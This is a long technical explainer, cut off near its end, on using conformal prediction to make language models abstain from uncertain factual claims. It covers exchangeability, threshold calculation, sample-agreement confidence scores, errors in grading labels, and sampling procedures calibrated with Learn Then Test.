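# Calibrated abstention for factual claims by language models, using prediction sets

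## Abstention, calibration data and the conformal guarantee

A language model will answer almost any question, and some of its answers are false. Calibrated abstention lets the model withhold an answer, or some of the claims in it, when a number computed for the answer falls on the wrong side of a cut-off. A claim is a single statement that a reader could judge true or false by itself. A calibration set determines the cut-off so that an error rate chosen in advance holds. This set consists of questions with known correct answers and is used only for this purpose.

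The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. The method requires no theory of the model, and it works even if the model is poor and the distribution of questions is unknown. It does require the calibration questions and the new question to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability distribution is the same whatever order they are in. Most of the later argument depends on this condition.

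### Why a model guesses

Models state falsehoods in the same fluent, definite tone as truths, and the field's word for this is hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a small example. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open-source model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. (The disagreement is itself informative, and scores computed from repeated samples exploit it.)

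Their explanation has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern from which a model could infer them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, then by their bound we should expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

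Later training could teach the model to hold back on such questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of success has a better expected score than an abstention. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. They propose stating a confidence target t with each question and subtracting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1−p)·t/(1−t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. The paper supports its argument about which behaviour scores best with theorems and a survey of benchmarks, but it doesn't test a model trained under the new rule.

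*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations of hallucination. One is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. The other is training on human ratings, since raters prefer responses that agree with them. The impossibility proof doesn't settle the matter, because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a system that answers from a fixed table of questions, does sums with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. Such a system is nearly useless, however. A system can always avoid errors by abstaining, so the practical problem is to achieve a chosen error rate while abstaining no more than necessary.

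### Two meanings of "calibrated"

A confidence target is useful only to the extent that the model's confidence is accurate. In the older statistical sense, a forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match the frequencies, so that it rains on about 70% of the days with a forecast of 70% rain. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, published in 2023 and reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and noticeably less so after reinforcement learning. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, by Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, lists poor calibration among the common failings of language systems.

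Conformal prediction calibrates a threshold. It uses the scores that correct answers receive on labelled examples to set the threshold so that a target error rate α holds for new examples. The scores need not be accurate probabilities, or probabilities at all. A model that reports 99% confidence in nearly everything forecasts poorly, but if its right answers tend to get 99.4% and its wrong ones 98.9%, its scores are still usable, because only their order affects the calculation. The guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise. However, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) stresses that a useless score gives a valid but useless result. From here on, "calibration" means setting this threshold.

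### Exchangeability

Each example is a pair of a question and its correct answer. The pairs Z₁ to Zₙ form the calibration set, and Zₙ₊₁ is the new case. These n + 1 pairs are exchangeable if their joint distribution is the same in every order, so any sequence of examples is exactly as probable as any reshuffling of it.

Exchangeability differs from independence, under which learning one outcome doesn't change the odds of the others. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives an example with two yes-or-no variables, adapted here to a model answering two questions. Suppose the model gets both right with probability 1/8, both wrong with probability 1/8, only the first right with probability 3/8 and only the second right with probability 3/8. Swapping the questions changes none of these probabilities, so the two outcomes are exchangeable. They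 are not independent, because the model has a 1/2 chance of getting the second question right overall, but only a 1/4 chance if it gets the first right.

Independence alone does not guarantee exchangeability. If 99 questions are drawn from a pub quiz and then a hundredth from a hospital ward, all independently, they are not exchangeable because the hospital question always comes last. Independent draws from the same distribution (i.i.d.) are always exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a fixed list, although they are not independent, since a question already drawn cannot come up again. An experimenter who shuffles a benchmark and splits it in two therefore gets exchangeable data. The questions put to a deployed assistant are not shuffled in this way, and Campos and colleagues call the exchangeability assumption unrealistic in many language applications.

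### From labelled questions to a threshold

Conformal prediction in its basic form does not return an answer. It returns a prediction set, a set of candidate answers built to contain the correct one with a chosen probability, and that probability is the coverage of the set. With a target error rate of α the coverage should be at least 1 − α. The common version, split conformal prediction, keeps the data for building the model and its score apart from the data for the threshold. (An older version, full conformal prediction, uses all the data for both jobs, but it retrains the model for every candidate answer, which nobody will do with a large language model.)

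A confidence score is high when an answer is likely to be correct. The conformal literature mostly uses the reverse, a nonconformity score, which is high when the question and answer fit badly together. For a multiple-choice question, a natural nonconformity score for an option is one minus the probability the model assigns to it.

1. Fix the score function, using no calibration data.
2. For each of the n calibration questions, compute the nonconformity score of the correct answer. Call these S₁ to Sₙ.
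3. Sort them from smallest to largest and take the one of rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This is the threshold.
4. For a new question, put into the prediction set every candidate answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold were 0.85, for example, the set for a new multiple-choice question would contain every option with a probability of at least 0.15. That could be anywhere from one option to all four.

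The correct answer to the new question also has a score, Sₙ₊₁, which nobody can compute without knowing the answer. The prediction set contains the correct answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is at or below the threshold, so the guarantee depends only on the probability of that event.

We assume for now that no two scores are equal, and rank all n + 1 of them together. The same function produced every score, so if the examples are exchangeable, the scores are too. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1, and the informal proof in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) relies on this. The probability that the new score's rank is at most k is therefore k/(n + 1).

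That ranking includes the new score, whereas the threshold comes from the calibration scores alone. Even so, the new score falls at or below the threshold exactly when it is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores. If it is among them, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so the threshold, which is the k-th smallest calibration score, lies above it. If it is not, at least k calibration scores lie below it, and the threshold is one of those. So the new score falls at or below the threshold with probability exactly k/(n+1). Since k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, this probability is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n+1).

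The n + 1 in the formula makes a noticeable difference with small samples. With ten calibration examples and α = 0.1, the formula gives rank ⌈9.9⌉ = 10, so the cut-off is the tenth smallest score, and a new example falls at or below it with probability 10/11, or about 91%. Using n instead of n + 1 would put the cut-off at the ninth smallest score. Nine of the ten calibration examples fall at or below that score, but a new example does so with probability 9/11, or about 82%, which is below the 90% target.

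Ties between scores do not weaken the lower bound on coverage, but they can push coverage above the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues bound the excess by 1/(n+1) plus the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score. Ties are likely with some language model scores, such as the share of ten samples that agree, because they can take only a handful of values.

A more common way to lose the guarantee is to use the calibration set twice. In one exercise in the same textbook, a user compares two models on the calibration data, keeps the one with the smaller error, and sets its threshold from the same data. The proof of coverage at the target level then no longer applies, even if the data are exchangeable, because the choice favoured whichever model happened to do well on those examples. For a language model, the prompt wording, sampling settings and scoring rule also have to be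 final before anyone looks at the calibration labels.

### Ninety-nine examples, and eight

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the required rank is ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90. The threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 nonconformity scores, and if there are no ties, the coverage is exactly 90/100. On a confidence scale, where higher is better, the same threshold is the tenth lowest confidence among the correct calibration answers.

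With n = 8, the required rank is ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, but there are only eight scores, so no finite threshold meets the target. The convention is to set the threshold to infinity, which puts every possible answer in the prediction set. The guarantee then holds trivially, but the set gives the user no information.

An equivalent procedure using p-values shows more clearly why eight calibration examples are too few. The p-value for a candidate answer is one plus the number of calibration scores at least as large as the candidate's, all divided by n + 1. It tests the hypothesis that the candidate belongs with the calibration examples, and the candidate stays in the set if the p-value is greater than α. With eight examples the p-value is always at least 1/9, or about 0.11, so at α = 0.1 every candidate stays in the set, however absurd.

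With n calibration examples, the threshold is finite only if the error rate α is at least 1/(n+1). An error rate of 10% therefore requires at least nine examples, 5% requires 19 and 1% requires 99. With these minimums, the threshold is the largest score in the calibration set, so a single unusual question can raise it enough to make the prediction sets very large.

### What "marginal" averages over

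The guarantee that "coverage is at least 90%" is marginal, meaning that the probability is averaged over both the new question and the draw of the calibration set. If the whole procedure were repeated many times, each time with fresh calibration questions, a new threshold and one new test question, the prediction set would contain the correct answer in at least 90% of the repetitions. In practice, a user collects one calibration set and applies its threshold to thousands of questions, and the long-run coverage of that threshold can be above or below 90%.

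When the examples are i.i.d. and the scores continuous, we can calculate how far coverage is likely to fall above or below the target. Replacing each score with the fraction of the population's scores at or below it gives values spread uniformly between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution. The threshold's value on this scale is its coverage on new questions. For n = 99 and α = 0.1, coverage is therefore distributed like the 90th smallest of 99 independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, which is a Beta(90, 10) distribution. Its mean is 0.9, and its variance is α(1−α)/(n+2) = 0.09/101, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.03.

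| Calibration examples (α = 0.1) | Rank of the threshold | Standard deviation of coverage | Calibration sets with coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0.09 | 23% |
| 99 | 90 | 0.03 | 6% |
| 999 | 900 | 0.009 | fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

With 99 examples, about 46% of calibration sets yield a threshold whose true coverage is below the advertised 90%, mostly by a little. This is consistent with the guarantee, which controls only the mean coverage across calibration sets (*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, 2026). How often a calibration set gives coverage that is too low depends on the lower tail of the coverage distribution. For most purposes, Angelopoulos and Bates recommend around 1,000 examples, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%.

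Someone who cannot collect more calibration examples can instead reduce the risk of low coverage by using a higher-ranked calibration score as the threshold. With 99 examples, using the 94th smallest score instead of the 90th cuts the chance that coverage falls below 90% from 46% to about 6%. The prediction sets get larger or stay the same size, so a system that answers only when the set is small will abstain more.

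The Beta distribution requires an assumption about all future questions, whereas the marginal guarantee requires only that the calibration examples and the next question be exchangeable. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the distribution for i.i.d. examples and warn that this weaker exchangeability is not enough. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives the same distribution from exchangeability, but the assumption must cover the infinite sequence of later questions.

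The finite test set adds further noise to the coverage measured in an experiment. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that measured coverage follows a Beta-Binomial distribution, which is always wider than the Beta alone. With 99 calibration questions and 100 test questions, the standard deviation of the measured coverage rises from 0.03 to about 0.04. If theory gives 90%, a single run at 85% is therefore not evidence of a fault, nor is one at 94% evidence of a good method. Careful experimenters repeat the random split many times and report the average for this reason.

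More calibration data reduce the variation in coverage between calibration sets, and more test questions reduce the noise in measuring coverage. But the guarantee also averages over questions, and neither changes that. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B, with prediction sets that always contain the truth for A and never for B. Coverage is 90%, which meets the guarantee. If group A were well-documented facts and group B obscure ones, the sets would miss the truth on most questions from a user who asks mostly about obscure people, however large the calibration set.

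Without further assumptions, no method can give a useful guarantee for every individual question when the questions vary continuously. But if the questions fall into a modest number of kinds that can be recognised before the answer is known, calibrating a separate threshold for each kind gives a guarantee for each. Each kind then needs its own calibration examples. At α = 0.1, a finite threshold requires at least nine examples per kind, so eleven kinds need at least 99 in total.

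## Agreement between samples and correctness against a reference

An abstaining system relies on two comparisons that are easy to confuse. The system computes a score by comparing several answers from the same model with one another. It can do this for every new question because it does not need to know the correct answer. Someone labels each calibration question by comparing the model's answer with a reference answer and recording it as correct or incorrect. New questions have no reference answer, so they cannot be labeled this way.

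Answers that agree are more often correct, but they all come from the same model. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, notes that repeated sampling can expose disagreement but that agreement supplies "no independent witness". Calibrating on agreement alone therefore doesn't guarantee truth. Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Conformal Inference*, use a model's outputs, without labels, to build prediction sets that contain the model's next response with a chosen probability. If a model nearly always gives the same wrong answer, a set containing only that answer satisfies the guarantee. To tie the sets to factual correctness, Pang and colleagues add a second calibration step that compares outputs with reference answers.

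### Scores from repeated samples

Suppose a system asks a model ten times when the University of Tartu in Estonia was founded, and the model chooses the words of its answers with some randomness. Seven samples give 1632, which is correct, two give 1802 and one gives 1919, each in slightly different words.

An answer's match count is the number of other samples that match it. Each 1632 answer matches six others, each 1802 answer matches one, and the 1919 answer matches none. The system picks an answer with the highest count, here 1632 with a count of 6, and abstains if that count is below the threshold. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) have the model itself rate, from 0 to 10, how similar two answers to the question are, and count a rating above a fixed value as a match. Ten samples form 45 pairs to compare, and the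 number of pairs grows with the square of the number of samples.

The expected match count, also from Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, needs fewer calls to the model. For each answer, the system shows the model the other answers in one query and asks how many of them mean the same as that answer. The score is the average of the possible replies, weighted by the probability that the model gives to each. If it gives 0.7 to "6", 0.2 to "5" and 0.1 to "7", the score is 4.2 + 1.0 + 0.7 = 5.9. The score can take any value in a range, so ties are rarer and the threshold can be set more finely. Computing it requires access to the probabilities of tokens, the words and word pieces that a model writes one at a time. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tested a version of both scores that needs less computation. The model writes one answer without randomness, and the system compares only that answer with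 ten random samples, using ten comparisons or a single counting query.

Claim frequency applies the same idea to single claims. It is the share of samples that support a claim, so the claim that the university dates from 1632 has a frequency of 7/10. For a long answer, a model first lists the claims, and the system then checks each one against every other sample.

Semantic entropy measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other in the context of the question. The entropy is −Σ p ln p, where the sum is over clusters and p is the probability of each cluster. The standard version computes p from token probabilities. A discrete version uses the fraction of samples in each cluster and performed about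 as well. With fractions of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30. High entropy means low confidence, so a system has to negate the entropy to use it as a confidence score.

Sequence log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote, so it needs no extra samples. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the sum is −0.38. Further tokens cannot raise it, so a full sentence usually scores lower than a bare date even if both are right. Dividing by the number of tokens reduces this penalty, although Farquhar and colleagues concede that the correction has little theoretical justification.

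| Score | Value for the 1632 answer | Access needed | Work beyond the first answer (ten samples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match count | 6 of 9 | Text only | 9 samples, 45 comparisons |
| Expected match count | 5.9 | Token probabilities | 9 samples, 10 counting queries |
| Claim frequency | 0.7 | Text only | 9 samples, 1 query to list claims, 9 checks per claim |
| Semantic entropy (discrete) | 0.80 | Text only | 9 samples, up to 90 entailment checks |
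| Sequence log-probability | −0.38 | Token probabilities | None |

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes generating ten answers per question as prohibitive in many practical cases. The samples do give a better ranking of answers. Farquhar and colleagues measured this by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, and entropy computed over exact wordings averaged 0.691. These figures are dated, since they come from 2023 models such as Llama 2.

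### Where agreement misleads

Sampling cannot expose an error that the model repeats every time. If all ten samples gave 1802, the match count would be 9, the claim frequency 1 and the entropy 0, the best possible values. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect confabulations, wrong answers that change with the random seed, and they say that it does not help with repeated errors such as misconceptions learned from the training data.

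*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how common repeated errors are. It called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the answer the model gave without randomness. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors.

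On trivia questions, semantic entropy separated Qwen2.5-14B's inconsistent errors from its right answers with an AUROC of 0.91. For self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer, the AUROC was 0.44, worse than chance. This follows almost by definition, since unanimous answers have an entropy near zero. A more informative result is that a classifier trained on the model's internal activations also did worse on self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.96 for inconsistent ones. Llama 3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one, and adding a classifier on Llama's activations raised the 0.85 to 0.93.

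Questions with several right answers cause the opposite failure. Asked to name a European capital, a model might give ten different ones, all correct, and every match count would be zero. For comparisons with a reference, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues suggest that two answers should match if they are equally correct responses to the question, such as London and Paris. A system could use the same rule to compute its score, but its comparisons would then depend on the model's judgments of which answers are correct, and it might count two wrong answers as equally good.

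It is difficult to decide how strictly to compare paraphrases. Comparing strings treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. The entailment test corrects this, but it can also be too strict. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method of Farquhar and colleagues put the two answers in separate clusters and predicted a confabulation, although the difference probably did not matter to the question.

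Long answers to the same question may agree on some claims and differ on others. Ten biographies of one person could agree on the birthplace and profession but give ten different dates of death. If the system compares whole biographies strictly, no two match and it withholds everything. If it compares them leniently, they all match and it gives a date of death despite the disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues avoided both problems by scoring claims separately. They tested this on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, which contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. Generating a sentence again might produce one about another fact, so for each claim a model instead wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, giving 18 new answers per claim.

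These new answers continue the text written so far, so an earlier false claim can influence them. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. There were nearly four times as many of these later false claims as first ones. The result is one author's and covers four Qwen3 models of at most 8 billion parameters, so the effect could differ in much larger models.

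### What a poor score costs

The conformal guarantee holds for any score, so these failures lead to more abstention without breaking it. Suppose a model gets 20% of questions wrong, and the target is that at most 5% of all questions receive a wrong answer. If we ignore the small correction for a finite calibration set, a perfect score lets the system meet the target by withholding 15% of its answers, all of them wrong. A random score cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, so the system has to withhold 75% of its answers to meet the same target, and four in five of those are right.

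Repeated errors can make a target error rate unreachable for a system that relies on agreement between samples. Suppose all samples give the same wrong answer on 8% of all questions. Those answers have the highest possible score, so any threshold that removes them also removes every other answer, including the unanimous right ones. The system can then meet a 5% target only by abstaining on everything.

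Calibration can compensate for a bad score because it uses the labels to measure how often high-scoring answers are wrong. If the labels are wrong, the procedure has no way to correct them.

### How an answer gets its label

A match function is a rule for deciding whether an answer agrees with the reference answer. The simplest is exact match, which requires the two strings to be identical, perhaps after lowercasing them and removing punctuation. It rejects "in 1632" when the reference is "1632".

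Word overlap is a less strict measure. Recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Farquhar and colleagues count a short answer as correct if its F1 score is above 0.5.

A correct answer can get a low F1 score because it is long. In Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when a person was free to do something, one question asks when Jennifer could have gone to the library, and the reference is "1pm to 4pm". The reply "Jennifer could have gone to the library between 1pm and 4pm" contains all three words of the reference, so its recall is 1. Only three of its eleven words are in the reference, so its precision is 0.27 and its F1 is 0.43. If the model gave a 100-word explanation that used each reference word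 once, the F1 would fall to 0.06, and the correct answer would count as wrong.

Recall can also give a wrong answer a high score. In the puzzle, Jennifer drives from 10am to 1pm and is at a yoga studio from 4pm to 7pm. Any reply that retells this schedule contains all the words of the reference answer, "1pm to 4pm", even if its conclusion is wrong.

A model can also be given the question, the reference and the answer, and asked whether the answer agrees with the reference. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 reply yes or no for their sentence-length answers, and compared its verdicts with human ones. Researchers usually check the other three methods against human judgments too, but collecting these is slow, so they mostly do it on small samples.

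### A match function checked on 100 pairs

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues inspected 100 question-answer pairs by hand for each of two datasets, with answers from Google's Gemini Pro. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, F1 with a threshold of 0.25 and recall with a threshold of 0.5 made no mistakes, and the model judge made two. On Temporal Sequences, with the same thresholds, F1 made 45 mistakes and recall made 13. The model judge, which rated the similarity of answer and reference, made four with a threshold of 7. The comparison somewhat favours the judge, because they chose its threshold on the same 100 pairs but kept the F1 and recall thresholds from TriviaQA.

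They also bound the error that remains. Let C be the number of answers that are really wrong, L₂ the number that the match function marks as wrong, and L₁ the number of wrong answers that it accepts. The match function either marks or accepts each wrong answer, so C ≤ L₁ + L₂. Measuring L₂ requires no human, so an experimenter can do it on as many questions as the dataset offers. L₁ does require human checks, but raising the similarity threshold can only reduce it, and this is the property that conformal calibration needs. The rule is to take the lowest threshold for which (L₁ + 1)/(n + 1) is within a chosen tolerance. (The formula printed in the paper counts all answers marked as wrong in place of L₁. This is apparently a slip, since the argument works only with L₁.)

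The judge accepted at most four wrong answers among the 100 pairs, so on average the true error rate is at most 5/101, or just under five percentage points, above the measured one. For recall on TriviaQA, where the judge made no mistakes, the gap is at most 1/101, or about one point.

An allowance of five points for wrongly accepted answers is large for a system with a 5% error target, the stricter of the two targets that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues set on Temporal Sequences. Such a system can meet its target by the judge's count and still answer up to 10% of all questions wrongly. If it answers only half of the questions and all the wrongly accepted answers are among them, the allowance doubles to ten points among answered questions. The bound is also an average over draws of the 100 pairs. A judge that wrongly accepts an answer on 9% of questions has about a one in twenty chance of doing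 so on four or fewer of the 100 pairs.

### Judge errors in the calibration set

How a judge's errors affect the guarantee depends largely on whether they mark right answers as incorrect or wrong answers as correct. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are wrong, and someone flips one label in five at random. Because right answers are more common, most of the flips turn "correct" into "incorrect", and the measured error rate rises to 26%. Calibration then sets a stricter threshold than necessary, so the system abstains more often.

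A lenient judge does more harm. If it accepts a third of the wrong answers and makes no other mistakes, a measured error rate of 10% means a true rate of 15%. Testing the system with the same judge would not reveal the problem. Such leniency is plausible when the judge and the answering model share a misconception, though giving the judge a reference answer should make it less likely.

Theoretical work deals mainly with random label errors. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) first addressed them for prediction sets, but left open whether conformal risk control, the variant Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use to set their abstention threshold, is equally robust. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) covers thresholds that are updated as new examples come in. It shows that uniform label noise creates a gap between actual and promised coverage,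 and that a corrected loss function closes this gap if the noise rate is known. However, a model judge probably makes more errors on some kinds of question than on others, and measuring its error rate requires human labels.

Three methods from 2026 therefore use the model's verdict only as a score and calibrate on human labels. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) uses a small verifier model to score whether a cited source supports a claim, and calibrates a threshold that flags at least a share 1 − α of the unsupported citations. This guarantee holds even if the verifier is weak, though a weak verifier would flag more supported citations by mistake. The judge in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) decides whether an answer is correct, searches the web when it is uncertain, and passes the case to a person if it is still uncertain. Calibration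 bounds the error rate among the verdicts it gives, with a chosen level of confidence. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) calibrates a judge that picks the better of two responses and abstains when its preference is weak or changes when the responses are swapped. With a target error rate of 10%, about 9.7% to 9.9% of the verdicts it gave contradicted the human preference.

### Claims without a settled label

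Human labels are also limited, because people disagree about some claims. In *VeriTrail* (2025), annotators checked claims against source articles. On claims where at least one of them reported uncertainty, their agreement dropped to an alpha of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

One remedy is to discard the difficult cases. The multilingual benchmark *MUCH* (2025) keeps only samples on which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed about every claim, which leaves 20,751 of 34,145 claims. Agreement between human annotators (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.80 before this filter and 0.92 after it. The remaining disagreements often arise because the Wikipedia page used lacks the information to settle a claim. A threshold calibrated on such data would reflect claims that are easy to judge. Claims in new answers would be unfiltered, so they would not be exchangeable with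 the calibration claims.

Another remedy is to decide in advance how to count unverifiable claims. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sorts claims into supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual, and treats only the supported ones as factual. A true claim that the verifier cannot confirm therefore counts as an error. This makes the rule cautious, and means that its 90% target applies to whether claims are supported rather than whether they are true.

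Subjective claims need not be harder to label than objective ones if the label records whether a claim is well grounded rather than whether it is right. *Peerify* (2026) labels claims in peer reviews this way. Its automated labels matched the human consensus on 90.1% of 142 subjective claims and 90.5% of 158 objective ones.

It is harder to judge what an answer should have contained. *One note in three* (2026) examines AI systems that write up medical consultations. Its verification panel confirmed 32.2% of the suspected errors in doses and measured values, but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. An earlier filter on the candidates may explain part of this difference. If calibration labels include only the errors that such a panel confirms, a note that leaves out an allergy could count as correct.

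Labels can also go out of date. Huang imagines a passage that names the previous holder of an office. That name is correct if the question asks who held the office according to the document, but not if it asks who holds it today. If the reference answer to the question about today was written before the office changed hands, grading against it counts the new holder as wrong and the old one as correct. Accepting the old holder has the same effect as using a lenient judge.

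Every conformal guarantee applies to correctness as defined by the rule that produced its labels. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), a claim counts as correct if a model's score for how well the reference supports it reaches a fixed value β. Lowering β would relabel some errors as correct, so the system could keep more claims at the same target error rate, even though the truth of each claim would be unchanged.

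## Sets of candidate answers that contain a correct one

Split conformal prediction scores every candidate answer and keeps those whose nonconformity score is at or below the threshold. This takes four comparisons for a multiple-choice question with four options, but it is impossible for free text, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² texts of only five tokens. Stating the set as a rule, such as "every text that scores at most 0.85", would be of little use because a reader couldn't tell from the rule which texts satisfy it.

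*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) calibrates a procedure that samples answers from a language model one at a time. Calibration determines which answers the procedure keeps and when it stops sampling. The aim is a set with at least one correct answer, where "correct" means that the answer passes the match function.

### Sampling until the set is good enough

The procedure has three thresholds and a cap on the number of samples. For each question it starts with an empty set and repeats these steps:

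1. Sample a new answer from the model.
2. Discard the answer if its quality is below the quality threshold. Quality here is the probability that the model gave to the text, adjusted for length.
3. Discard the answer if it is too similar to one already in the set. Similarity is a measure of word overlap, and the similarity threshold decides how much is too much.
4. Otherwise, add the answer to the set.
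5. Compute a confidence score for the whole set and stop if it reaches the confidence threshold. If it doesn't, go back to step 1, unless the number of samples has reached the cap.

Quach and colleagues tried several confidence scores for the set. The simplest is the number of samples drawn so far. Others are the highest quality score of any answer in the set and the sum of all the answers' quality scores.

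One of their examples is a news story about boat debris off the coast of Oregon. Of the first 19 summaries, the procedure discarded 11 as near-duplicates and kept eight. Only the 19th counted as correct, and its quality score was the second lowest of the eight. A stricter quality threshold would have made the set smaller but could also have removed the only correct summary.

### Choosing the thresholds by hypothesis tests

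Calibration can set a single threshold by sorting the scores and picking one by its rank, but three interacting thresholds require a different method. Quach and colleagues use Learn Then Test, a framework that Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and their collaborators introduced in 2021. It treats each combination of thresholds as a hypothesis and accepts only those that pass a statistical test.

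To test a combination, one runs the sampling procedure with it on all n calibration questions and counts the misses, which are the questions whose set contains no correct answer. The null hypothesis is that the combination would miss on more than a share ε of new questions. The p-value is the binomial probability of seeing at most the observed number of misses in n questions if the true miss rate were exactly ε. The combination passes if the p-value is at most δ.

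With 100 calibration questions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a combination passes with at most four misses, because four give a p-value of 0.024 and five give 0.058. The target would allow ten misses on average. With 1,000 questions, a combination passes with up to 84 misses, so more calibration data let the system work closer to its target.

When many combinations are tested, some bad ones will pass by luck. Ten values for each threshold give 1,000 combinations, and if all of them were slightly too error-prone, up to 50 could pass at δ = 0.05. Quach and colleagues avoid this by using part of the calibration data to select promising combinations and order them from most to least likely to pass. They then test the combinations in that order on the remaining data and stop at the first failure. A bad combination can be accepted only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which happens with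 probability at most δ. From the combinations that pass, they choose the one that best balances keeping sets small with drawing few samples after a correct answer has already appeared.

The resulting guarantee has two levels:

P( P(the set contains a correct answer | calibration set) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is over new questions, with the calibration set held fixed, and the outer probability is over draws of the calibration set. The target error rate is ε, elsewhere called α. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of calibration sets give a threshold whose true coverage is 90% or more. The marginal guarantee is weaker because, with 99 calibration examples, it allows nearly half of all calibration sets to give coverage below 90%.

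The two-level guarantee requires i.i.d. questions, a stronger condition than exchangeability. Like the marginal guarantee, it holds on average over questions and may not hold for a particular kind of question. Quach and colleagues prove that the guarantee also holds for true correctness if the match function errs only by rejecting correct answers.

### How many samples are enough

Suppose each sample is right with probability 0.4, independently of the others, and the target is ε = 0.1. The probability that k samples are all wrong is 0.6ᵏ, which is 13% for four samples and 7.8% for five, so five samples are enough.

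Real questions differ in difficulty, so an average chance of 0.4 that a sample is right does not determine how many samples the system needs. If half of the questions have a 0.7 chance of a right sample and the other half a 0.1 chance, all five samples are wrong on 30% of questions. The system needs 16 samples to get below 10%, whereas five would be enough if every question had a 0.4 chance.

Now suppose that the model has no chance of sampling a correct answer on 15% of questions, perhaps because it never learned the fact, and a 0.4 chance per sample on the rest. A set of five samples then contains no correct answer on about 22% of questions, and a set of 20 on just over 15%, so taking more samples can't lower the miss rate to 10%.

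### The experiments of 2023 and two later comparisons

Quach and colleagues tested their procedure on three tasks, with at most 20 samples per question and δ = 0.05. A small image-to-text model wrote reports on chest X-rays, a fine-tuned T5-XL model summarised news articles, and LLaMA-13B answered TriviaQA questions after seeing 32 examples. The researchers graded the TriviaQA answers by exact match. They ran 100 trials per task, each with a new random split of the data. On TriviaQA, each split left about 2,900 questions for the hypothesis tests.

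The miss rate, averaged over the trials, never exceeded the target. This matches the theory but is a weak test of the two-level guarantee, which limits how many individual trials exceed the target. More than 5% of trials could exceed the target even when the average is below it.

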